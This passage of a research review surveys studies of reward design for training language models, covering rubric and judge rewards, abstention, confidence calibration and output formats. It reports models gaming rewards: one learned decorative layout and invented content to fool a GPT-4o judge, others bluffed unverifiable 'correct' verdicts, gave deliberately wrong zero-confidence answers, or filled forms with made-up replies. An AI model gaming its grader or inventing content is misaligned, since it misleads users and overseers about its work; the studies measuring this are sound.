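These results support the claim that summing does harm, since regrouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shortening the answers recovered almost none. But adding one missing criterion to the ordinary sum helped nearly as much as regrouping, so omissions matter too. The results also give little reason to require that every criterion in a group hold, because asking the judge for one overall score worked equally well in medicine. Protocol-level rubrics had a clearer advantage in science, where they recovered 7.5 of the 11.2 points lost, while the simpler changes recovered at most 3.2.

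Every version in the table scores well below the untrained model on appropriateness. Scores on the dimensions are still added together, so extra material can still raise the total, and answers under the protocol-level rubric were about three times as long as the untrained model's. A model trained to imitate responses selected for high rubric scores did better on appropriateness, reaching 66.3, with coverage about equal to that of the protocol-level rubric. But it lost accuracy on other tests, including 5.7 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

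In Rubric Dropout, Yang and colleagues removed a random share of the criteria at each training step, usually 30% or 50%, and scored all the outputs for a prompt on the ones that remained. They didn't change the criteria themselves or the way the scores were summed. They wanted to make shortcuts less dependable. An opening summary in bullet points may satisfy "well organized" on every prompt, but it earns nothing for doing so on the steps where that criterion is removed.

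They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge for evaluation. In the ordinary medical run with 8 billion parameters, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. These are the stronger judge's scores with and without dropout:

| 8-billion-parameter model | Peak | Average over steps 400 to 600 |
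|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, half the criteria dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it, and most of these comparisons rest on one run per setting. One likely reason for the limited benefit is that dropping a share *f* of the criteria multiplies an output's average lead over its group by 1 − *f*, which GRPO would cancel when it divides by the standard deviation. That leaves only noise, which is largest when an output is ahead because of a single heavily weighted criterion. Random removal also can't add a criterion that the rubric never had. Removing groups of near-duplicate criteria together helped a little more, by 0.8 to 2.8 points.

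Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given a much better model than continuing with dropout. Finding the peak normally takes a second, more expensive judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a substitute that uses only the model's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the prompt, let the model write answers, and measure how much less probable those answers become without the rubric. The gap narrows as the model learns to write such answers unprompted. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the peak in the reference judges' score.

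### A layout that raised the grade

A judge can also accidentally turn an accuracy reward into a format reward. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a Qwen3-4B model trained to answer factual questions, with GPT-4o comparing its answers with the correct ones. Around step 400, its judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a separate set of short factual questions, began to climb from about 5% to about 95%. The model had begun to use headings, bold text, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context", some with invented content.

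In a sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. Before training, 8.0% had contained it, so the model had not become better at answering. Su does not explain why the 31.3% is so far below the 95% on the training curve. The judge made its mistakes consistently, giving at least 95% of the answers the same grade in all five repeated runs.

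Su then had GPT-4o reformat the untrained model's answers without changing their content, and judged accuracy rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. Su doesn't report whether the rewriting introduced any reference answers, so layout may not explain the whole increase. This was the only one of 16 runs in which a model found the shortcut. After Su replaced the long grading instructions with a five-line prompt that asked only whether two answers meant the same thing, the problem did not return in many later runs.

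### How far the judges' own biases weaken these results

Judges in these studies both reward the models and measure the damage, so a shared bias could distort the findings. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested for layout bias with pairs of answers that differed in only one feature. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 75.75% of the time, while an unbiased judge would choose each about 50% of the time. Reward models can acquire the same bias from very little data. Adding examples that favored lists, amounting to 0.7% of the training data, raised one model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. These judges are old by now, but Su's result suggests that the weakness persisted in at least one later model.

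If judges favor long, elaborate answers, that bias would affect the two groups of experiments in opposite ways. Training on constraints made answers shorter, and the judge's instructions asked for depth, so the measured loss of quality may be larger than the real loss. The one-word answers are bad by any standard, but the average fall from 4.51 to 2.96 is less certain. Training on rubrics made answers longer, so this bias should have favored the trained models, yet judges without a rubric still preferred the original models in medicine.

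However, Mahmoud and colleagues told those judges that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, accurate answer. That standard is sensible, but it builds part of the conclusion into the test. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows how much the result can depend on the choice of judge. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave more weight to completeness, and GPT-5.6-luna to focus. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model, so that result is much firmer.

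Comparisons with human experts offer only modest reassurance. In medicine, Mahmoud and colleagues' reference judges scored between 79.7 and 80.9 on a 100-point measure of agreement with experts' verdicts. The weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3, and the strong one scored 80.2. The panel of reference judges was therefore somewhat better than the weak judge and no better than the strong one, even though its members came from different companies and all had to agree before a credit counted as wrong. These comparisons used answers from older models that had not trained against any of the judges. None of the studies had physicians compare a trained model's answers with those of the original model.

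Yang and colleagues correctly argue that a fixed bias cannot make one judge's score fall while another's rises, but a bias against a particular style could do so as the model adopts that style. Tests with fixed answers avoid this problem. On MedQA, training on summed rubrics lowered accuracy by 2.6 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and by 0.2 for the 8-billion one. In medicine, the training therefore seems to have mostly harmed how the models answer open questions, with little loss of medical knowledge.

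## Training experiments on honest uncertainty

Sometimes a model should decline to answer because the question lacks information or the model doesn't know. Researchers call this abstention. A reward for matching a reference answer gives abstention no credit, and a format reward can discourage it further if "I don't know" doesn't fit the required form.

The scores that Xie and colleagues published for their logic puzzles illustrate the problem. Suppose the model puts "I don't know" between the answer tags, where the program can't read it as an answer:

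| Output | Format score | Answer score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong guess | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| "I don't know", accepted as well formed | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| "I don't know", rejected as malformed | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Even a guess with no chance of being right earns half a point more than abstaining. This difference is calculated from the published scores, not observed. It assumes that a completely wrong answer loses 1.5 points, although the published rule assigns that score to a partial mismatch.

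The half-point gap exists because an unreadable answer scores worse than a wrong one. The format reward doesn't affect the gap when both outputs receive it, but if the format check rejects the abstention, the gap grows to 2.5 points. A developer could fix this by having the extractor recognize "I don't know" and give it an answer score of 0. Abstaining would then score 1 point in total. Attempting a puzzle with a chance *p* of success would score 3.5*p* − 0.5 on average, so abstaining would score higher whenever *p* was below 43%.

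Simpler rewards also encourage guessing. If a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0, guessing can't lower the score. Kalai and colleagues made this argument about how developers grade language models, and they proposed a quiz with a different scoring rule. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their rule, under which a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1−*t*), where *t* is the confidence above which the model should answer. With *t* at 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering scores better than abstaining on average only if the model is right more than three times in four.

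### The hallucination tax

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) measured how an accuracy reward affects abstention. The researchers trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition maths problems, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The prompts told the models to box "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. The researchers tested the models on three sets of questions that have no answer, such as word problems with a missing condition. After training, all four models refused less often on all three sets. On the word problems, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%.

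To fix this, they had another model, o3-mini, rewrite some of the training problems to make them unsolvable, and these made up 10% of the training set. On the rewritten problems, only "I don't know" earned the point. The table compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on the ordinary problems with the same model trained on the mixture.

| Test | Measure | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
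| Rewritten competition problems | Refusal | 2% | 90% |
| Unanswerable word problems | Refusal | 8% | 85% |
| Unanswerable factual questions | Refusal | 9% | 99% |
| GSM8K | Accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| MATH500 | Accuracy | 72% | 72% |
| OlympiadBench | Accuracy | 25% | 23% |
| Minerva (undergraduate problems) | Accuracy | 23% | 19% |
| AMC 2023 | Accuracy | 57% | 50% |

The repair works, but it lowers accuracy by up to seven points. Flawed training data may explain part of the drop. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's rewritten problems and judged 87% to be truly unanswerable. If the sample is representative, about one in eight of the "unanswerable" training problems could be solved, and the reward penalized the model for solving them.

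The 99% on factual questions is also less impressive than it looks, because all five tests of answerable questions are about maths and can't show whether the model had started to refuse factual questions it could answer. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable also wasn't enough for every model. At that level, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B still refused only 1% of the rewritten competition problems, and it learned to refuse reliably only when the share was 30%.

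This experiment had no separate format reward, so the hallucination tax is evidence about accuracy rewards that give no credit for abstaining. Format still affects the measurement, because only a boxed "I don't know" counted as a refusal. A model that explained what was missing but boxed a different phrase would have counted as answering.

### Missing information and missing ability

A model can also detect that information is missing and answer anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, used GRPO to train a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on problems with missing premises, and had a judge model read the reasoning as well as the final answer. Training raised the model's abstention rate on such problems from 21.1% to 63.6%. But the trained model detected the missing information in 77.8% of cases,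 so it still invented a premise in many problems after detecting in its reasoning that one was missing.

Their remedy uses a format reward. Before it starts solving, the model must fill in a block that reviews the given information and ends with "answerable" or "unanswerable". If the verdict is "unanswerable", the reasoning must stop. A separate reward checks that the final response agrees with the verdict. With this method, the model abstained in nearly 100% of the cases where it had detected the problem. The method also includes worked examples and a small reward for length, so the format reward may explain only part of this result. Still, the result shows that a required form can support abstention if one of the permitted entries lets the model decline.

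Two other projects use formats that allow abstention. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, give the format reward to a boxed "I don't know". On an unanswerable question, that response also earns 0.3 points, plus 0.7 if the model correctly explains what is missing. The points for explaining guard against "I don't know" becoming an empty form. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained models on questions about dates, such as who was married to whom in a given year, and accepted "No Answer" between the answer tags.

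The table shows the total reward for well-formed outputs in these projects, assuming that a boxed "I don't know" always counts as good format in *Abstain-R1*. It leaves out the length reward, which is worth at most 0.1 points.

| Project | Answerable, right | Answerable, wrong | Answerable, abstains | Unanswerable, abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Liang and colleagues | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.3 or 2 |
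| Zhou and colleagues | 2.5 | 0.5 or more | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Gu and colleagues | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The last three rows include a format reward of 0.5 or 1 point, but a model gets it whether it answers or abstains, so it doesn't affect the choice. A wrong answer to an answerable question always earns at least as much as "I don't know". These rewards therefore teach a model to abstain when the question is defective but not when it is fine but too hard, and two of them punish abstaining on such hard questions.

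The developers did this because, without some penalty, a model could collect the abstention reward by calling every difficult problem unanswerable. But a user who asks a hard factual question needs the model to abstain when it lacks the knowledge to answer, and the reward for doing so has to depend on how likely the model is to be right.

### When a sure reward drives out an honest attempt

In *Honesty Is a Race* (November 2026), Bottman and Oblomkov work out how large such a reward can be. Their main analysis concerns a different kind of honesty, but the mathematics is the same. Suppose a model has to judge whether a program is correct. It can answer "buggy" and supply an input on which the program fails, and software can confirm the failure. It can also answer "correct", but testing can't confirm this because a program may pass every test and still contain a bug.

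The reward pays *b* for "correct", unchecked, and *r* for "buggy" with an input that works. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always earns *b*. An honest attempt to demonstrate the bug succeeds with probability *p* and earns *pr* on average. Training should therefore favor honesty when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

This is the same comparison as the earlier one between guessing and using a tool. The unchecked reward works much like a format reward, because any output in the right form receives it.

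In one experiment, a coding model with 3 billion parameters started with *p* = 0.735, and *b* was 0.3, so the break-even value of *r* was 0.41. With *r* at 0.39, the share of buggy programs that the model reported fell from 66% to 0% within 20 training steps and stayed there. With *r* at 0.82, the share was 74% after 100 steps.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven settings, with logic problems, two coding models and school maths. No run with a ratio above 1 ended with the honest response nearly gone. The exact threshold is less certain. For the coding models it lies between 0.95 and 2, and many of these bounds come from a single run. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters and were trained with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Dividing by it moves the threshold, and in one of their models the threshold moves to the point where *r* equals *b*.

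Some runs slightly below the threshold recovered, because *p* can rise during training. To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery, which gave an honest verdict a reward of *r* with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. The average reward was the same at the start, but the lottery did not reward improvement at proving verdicts.

On logic problems with a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the checker first became less honest and then recovered, ending with honest verdicts on 68% to 85% of the relevant problems. All four lottery runs ended at 1% or less. In the runs with the checker, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.86, which moved the ratio above 1. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race because the model has to improve before bluffing replaces the attempts it learns from.

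### The early dip and the cost of overpaying

Runs just above the threshold can also become less honest before they recover. The cause is the correct programs in the training set, on which "correct" is the right verdict. Training on them makes "correct" more likely everywhere, including on buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov include this pull as a term κ, so that a training step increases honesty only if

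$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

Here *p̃* is the model's success rate, weighted toward the problems on which it still gives both verdicts. κ is large at first and shrinks as the model settles on the right verdict for correct programs, because a group of identical verdicts doesn't push the model toward either one. At a ratio of 1.25, the coding model went from reporting 66% of bugs to reporting none, and had recovered to only 39% after 100 steps. A developer who stopped the run early would have concluded that the reward didn't work.

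Training on buggy programs alone removed the dip. But by step 30 the model called every correct program buggy.

Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily had a milder version of the same effect. At a ratio of 2, two coding models recognized correct programs about as often after training as before. At a ratio of 3, the share of correct programs they recognized fell from 80% to 45% in one model and from 74% to 52% in the other. The models found most of the bugs but also reported bugs that didn't exist, so a developer who measured only the share of bugs found would have thought they had improved.

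Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a large reward for verified honesty and reducing it once the model has improved. They tried this on a harder set of logic problems, with a final ratio of 0.92, calculated from the original model's success rate. Three runs that began with a phase rewarding only verified answers ended with honest verdicts on 78% to 82% of the relevant problems, compared with 20% to 47% for three runs without that phase.

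They also checked whether the bluffing models could still tell the two kinds of logic problem apart. Before training, they fitted a simple classifier to one model's internal activations to separate the two kinds. In the runs that later collapsed, the same classifier still ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time, so the activations still contained a distinction that the models had stopped reporting.

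### How much to pay for "I don't know"

With abstention the roles are reversed, because "I don't know" now earns a sure reward and answering is risky. Collapse then means abstaining on everything. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model that was right on 70% of the school maths problems it answered, giving it 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. Under the rule, collapse should begin once the penalty exceeds 2.3 points. The model still answered when the penalty was about 3, but abstained on nearly everything when it was about 9.

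Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) provide an independent check in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. They trained two models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with an added "I don't know" option. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, and they varied the reward for abstaining. Applying the rule from Bottman and Oblomkov requires adding 1 to every reward, so that a wrong answer earns nothing. The ratio is then 2*p* divided by 1 plus the original abstention reward. Before training, the smaller model, Granite 2B, was right on 48% of the questions it chose to answer, and Qwen 4B on 71%.

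| Reward for abstaining | Granite: ratio | Granite: right / wrong / abstained (%) | Qwen: ratio | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.92 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 2.82 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 1.28 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 1.88 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.96 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 1.41 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 1.09 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41 |

Granite stopped answering most questions just where its ratio fell below 1, and Qwen's ratio never fell that low. The match is striking because Jha and colleagues didn't design their experiment to test this rule, but they had only about 100 test questions. No single abstention reward suits all models, since a reward of 0.3 made Qwen much more careful but made Granite useless.

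Abstaining more often helps only if the model abstains on questions it would otherwise get wrong. Qwen did so with a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, and was right on 82% of the questions it still answered, compared with 71% before training. Granite did not when Jha and colleagues first trained it on worked examples in which a random 30% of the answers had been replaced with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it abstained on 21% of questions but was right on only 49% of the rest, about the same as before. It had learned to produce the phrase without learning when to use it, which is another kind of surface conformity.

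Granite almost never abstained on open-ended maths problems to begin with, and reinforcement learning alone didn't change this, because GRPO can't reinforce a response that the model doesn't produce. Jha and colleagues used a format reward for the medical questions but not for the maths. The tasks also differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show what the format reward did.

### Rewards for stated confidence

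Instead of choosing between an answer and "I don't know", a model can answer and state how confident it is. Its confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A method called RLCR, from Damani and colleagues, adds a penalty for miscalibration to the accuracy reward:

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

Here *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right:

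| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

The average reward is highest when the model reports its true probability of being correct. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. With RLCR, a model that reports its true chance of success *p* receives an average reward of *p*². This increases with *p*, so getting more answers right also raises the reward.

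Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model on factual questions with an algebraically equivalent reward. Accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, measured within groups of answers with similar confidence, fell from 38 percentage points to 5. Before training, the model stated confidence above 70% for most of its wrong answers, and afterwards it rarely did.

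A small average gap between confidence and accuracy doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% has no gap, but its confidence can't help anyone tell which answers to trust. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a weaker form of this problem in Qwen3-8B. Before training, the model stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its responses, and it mostly stated a few high numbers even when it was wrong. RLCR narrowed the average gap mostly by shifting responses among those few numbers. When the researchers moved from an easier maths test to a harder one, accuracy fell by 39.1% and average confidence by only 9.7%.

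The likely cause is again a lack of samples, since a model that almost never states 30% gets almost no feedback on doing so. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the model on examples with confidence values spread evenly across the scale before applying RLCR. With this extra step, the average gap was 8.6 points instead of 14.5 on maths tests, and 18.2 instead of 31.2 on other subjects.

RLCR alone did teach the model to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, though less well than it might have, so they go too far in claiming that it doesn't. In their own maths tests, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 72% of the time in the original model and 82% of the time after RLCR.

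### Rules that reward deliberate errors

A small change to the RLCR formula can give a model a higher reward for a deliberately wrong answer than for its best attempt. If a developer doubles the penalty for miscalibration, a model that honestly states its chance of success *p* scores 2*p*² − *p* on average, which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. With a 30% chance of being right, the model loses 0.12 points on average, but it would lose nothing by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence.

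Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and showed that it happens in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on questions about a set of source passages, with two passages removed at random. Questions are harder when the missing passages contain relevant information. The table gives accuracy after training.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
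| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with the penalty doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Accuracy plus a logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Penalty only, no accuracy reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As the theory predicts, doubling the penalty reduced accuracy most on hard questions, where it fell by more than half compared with accuracy-only training. The logarithmic penalty did more harm because it makes a deliberate error score better on average than a real attempt whenever the chance of being right is below 65%. Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. This looks like honest uncertainty and is perfectly calibrated, because the scoring counts "Unknown" as wrong, but the models could have answered many of these questions.

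The doubled penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of maths problems, even on easy problems where accuracy-only training reached 53%, but it made almost no difference on another set. Tan and colleagues don't know exactly when the hacking will appear, but a developer can avoid the incentive by checking the formula before training to make sure that the best average reward for honest confidence never falls as the chance of being right rises.

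### Format errors in the results

Few of these experiments vary only the format reward, but format can still affect their results. In one of Tan and colleagues' runs, Qwen3-4B often broke the required format on maths problems. This lowered its measured accuracy and so distorted its measured calibration, because a correct answer that the grading program can't read counts as a confident mistake.

Format may also explain an apparent gain in accuracy. Guo and colleagues trained a second model to write a special marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and none with it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher expected score when the chance of being right is below 57%. After training, the share of wrong answers with the marker rose from 38% to 59%, and accuracy rose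 from 17.7% to 28.5%.

The share of outputs that ended with the required answer line rose from 58.9% before training to 99.9% afterwards. If every output without that line counted as wrong, accuracy among the complete outputs was about 30% before and 29% after. The model probably answered more questions correctly because it had learned to finish its responses, as the Qwen maths models did when researchers rewarded only the format.

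## Tests of released models that vary only the output format or the scoring

Training can change both what a model answers and how it writes the answer, so a higher score afterwards may come from either. Researchers can separate the two without further training by scoring the same outputs with different answer extractors, or by asking a model the same question and requesting the answer in different forms. Tests with different extractors show that some apparent improvements are mostly changes in where the answer appears. A model may also invent an answer when the requested form has no room for "I don't know", although the evidence for this is clear for only one model.

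### The same answers, read by different extractors

In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) tested models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning, mainly on maths. Such models often score higher than their base models on multiple-choice questions about other subjects, and researchers tend to take this as a sign that the training helps beyond maths. One test question asks for a runner's average speed. Qwen2.5-7B, the base model, ends with a sentence naming option B, 5 m/s, as correct. The version that Zeng and colleagues trained from it puts the letter B in a box instead. Both answers are right, but an extractor that reads only boxed answers misses the base model's.

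On 500 questions from the same test, ARC-Challenge, this extractor shows a gain of 30.6 points from training. Lyu then scored the same outputs with a more flexible extractor, which accepts an answer in a box, after a phrase such as "the answer is", or alone on a line. If it finds no answer, the question counts as wrong for either model. The gain shrinks to 9.8 points. Lyu calls the missing 20.8 points the format gain:

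$$\text{format gain} = \big[a_{\text{trained}}(h) - a_{\text{base}}(h)\big] - \big[a_{\text{trained}}(f) - a_{\text{base}}(f)\big]$$

Here *a*(*h*) is a model's accuracy with an extractor copied from public code, and *a*(*f*) is its accuracy with Lyu's extractor. In this example, the format gain is 68% of the original gain.

Lyu made the same comparison for four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on three multiple-choice tests. Across the 46 comparisons in which the public extractor showed a clear gain and Lyu's extractor could read at least half of each model's outputs, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with Lyu's. Format gain therefore made up 82% of the 22.5 points. On free-form maths questions, both models in a pair boxed almost every answer, and extractors that read only the box showed almost no format gain.

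Three of the four trained models come from the project in which Zeng and colleagues left out the format reward. A model can therefore start boxing its answers more often without a separate reward for it.

Lyu's extractor might favor one model, so Lyu also had two language models read 2,720 of the responses, with a third to settle disagreements. Lyu gave the models the question and one response at a time, but not the correct answer. Based on their readings, the format gain was 77% of the total. No person has checked the responses.

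### How much the result depends on the extractor and the model

The outputs in the ARC-Challenge example give very different results with other extractors:

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|
| Two that read only the box | The last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's | A box or a clearly stated answer | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math's | A box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | A line starting with "Answer:" | −1.8 |

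Qwen2.5-Math's extractor finds answers in the base model's output that Lyu's extractor misses, mostly options written out in full on their own line, so even 9.8 points is probably too high. The loss in the last row is no more reliable, because none of Lyu's prompts included an instruction to write an "Answer:" line.

The 82% depends on the prompts Lyu wrote and the extractors Lyu chose for these tests, so it does not estimate how far published results are inflated. Zeng and colleagues' evaluation used a script based on Qwen2.5-Math's code, which also reads letters in the text. With that extractor, the format gain was 56% of the total in the comparisons where the extractor showed a clear gain. For one pair of models on one test, the share was 86% to 88% with Lyu's two main prompts but 31% with a prompt from an earlier pilot.

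The result also failed to hold for a larger model. Before testing a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 trained with DAPO, Lyu stated that a share below 40% would limit the finding to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. The share was 2.1%, with a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. The base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked, and the trained model rarely used a box when not asked, so training had not led the model to put its answers in boxes. With only one pair of base and trained models, we can't tell whether size, the training method or the base model explains the difference.

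Format can also make a trained model look worse. In *R3L*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer in think and answer tags. They warn that scores on tests unlike the training data can then fall below the original model's published scores, which were measured with boxed answers. Their GRPO-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 57.2% on MATH500, while Prabhudesai and colleagues measured 76.2% for the same model before training. Format may explain only part of that gap, because the test setups differ and the training may have made the model less capable.

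### Whether a required format lowers accuracy

In 2024, *Let Me Speak Freely?* reported that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in a restricted format such as JSON, which arranges text in named fields that software can read. Researchers have since disagreed about why. The prompt has to describe the format, and the model may have to reason inside it. Many developers also use constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

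Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that blocking tokens can't lower accuracy under certain conditions. They hold the prompt and the reasoning fixed and consider only the final answer. If *P*(*Y*\*) is the probability that the model writes the right answer *Y*\* in the required format, constrained decoding changes it to

$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T}$$

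*Z<sub>t</sub>* is the total probability the model gave the allowed tokens at step *t* on the way to the right answer. No *Z<sub>t</sub>* is above 1, so constrained decoding can only raise the right answer's probability or leave it unchanged. For example, if the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and puts a fifth of its probability on an invalid opening token, blocking that token raises the right answer's probability to 0.5. The proof assumes that the format permits the right answer and that a right answer in any other format counts as wrong. In tests on open models, constrained decoding generally matched or beat ordinary decoding when both used the same prompt and expected format.

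*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) also attributes most of the loss in accuracy to the prompt. Across six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and blocking tokens lowered it by another 1.6. Three recent commercial models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. The extractor mattered here too, because ordinary extraction missed correct maths answers inside some kinds of markup and so exaggerated the loss. The team used a judge model to score those answers.

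Hengxin Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found much larger losses. On hard maths problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when it had to answer in JSON, whereas in Lee and colleagues' tests its maths accuracy rose slightly. Differences between the JSON formats probably explain much of the disagreement. Fan's format required separate fields for the known values, the approach and each step with a check, and many of Haiku's answers hit the token limit before they were complete. But the token limit doesn't explain all of the losses, because GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with four times the limit.

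Stronger models lost less accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did equally well with and without JSON, and Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, a difference of seven questions out of 133. In both papers, letting the model reason freely and fill in the form afterwards recovered most of the lost accuracy. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from reasoning inside a demanding format, so requiring only a box around the final answer should reduce accuracy much less.

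### An unanswerable question in prose and in a form

All these questions have answers that fit the required format. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested what happens when the honest answer may not fit. The test gives a model a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply, and asks how people are reacting. The model has to answer in one of three ways:

1. In a few sentences of prose.
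2. In a JSON form with escape values, which are permitted entries that let the model decline to fill a field. Fields with a fixed list of options accept "insufficient evidence", and the others can be left empty.
3. In a JSON form that requires an overall sentiment, a list of themes and a representative quote, with no escape value.

Since the model can't see any replies, the test counts any concrete claim about them as invented. A program scores the forms and a judge model scores the prose. The table shows how often each model invented an answer, with 40 trials in nearly every case.

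| Model | Prose | Form with escape values | Form without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B (open) | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B (open) | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5's answers are the clearest evidence that the form matters. In prose, it wrote that it had no reply data, but in the form without escape values, it reported mixed opinion and listed three themes from replies it had never seen.

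The open models are weaker evidence because they usually invented a reaction in prose too. Usman says that all nine ignored the escape value, but Gemma 4 26B avoided inventing an answer in 40% of trials when it had one, while the other eight almost never did. Usman also ran five of the open models with constrained decoding that allowed the escape values. In about 200 trials, these models never used one for sentiment, themes or the quote, but used one 12 times for how controversial the post was.

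A second test used support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 again invented nothing in prose or with escape values, and invented something in all 20 trials without them. The results differed by field:

| Required field | What it accepts | Trials with an invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment | One option from a fixed list | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | A list | 3 of 20 |
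| Representative quote | Any text | 0 of 20 |

In the quote field, GPT-5.5 wrote that no quote was available. The sentiment field had no room for a disclaimer, so the model chose an option such as "frustrated". These results contradict Usman's summary, which says that GPT-5.5 quotes customers it never heard. GPT-5.5 also avoided inventing complaints in 17 of 20 trials with a required list, although Usman describes such lists as fields where no disclaimer fits. The evidence that GPT-5.5 invents answers is firm only for fields with a fixed set of options.

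### What the differences between models can't explain

Without escape values, Claude Haiku refused to fill in the social media form in all 40 trials, Claude Opus refused in 39 of 53, and Claude Sonnet usually invented the crowd's reaction. None of the three invented anything about the untranscribed calls. When the transcript was available, all three filled in every field correctly, as did GPT-5.5, so the Claude models' refusals depended on the missing evidence.

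Usman concludes that resistance to inventing answers comes from training, not size. Size doesn't predict how the models in this family rank, but the finished models may differ in their data and at every stage of training, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

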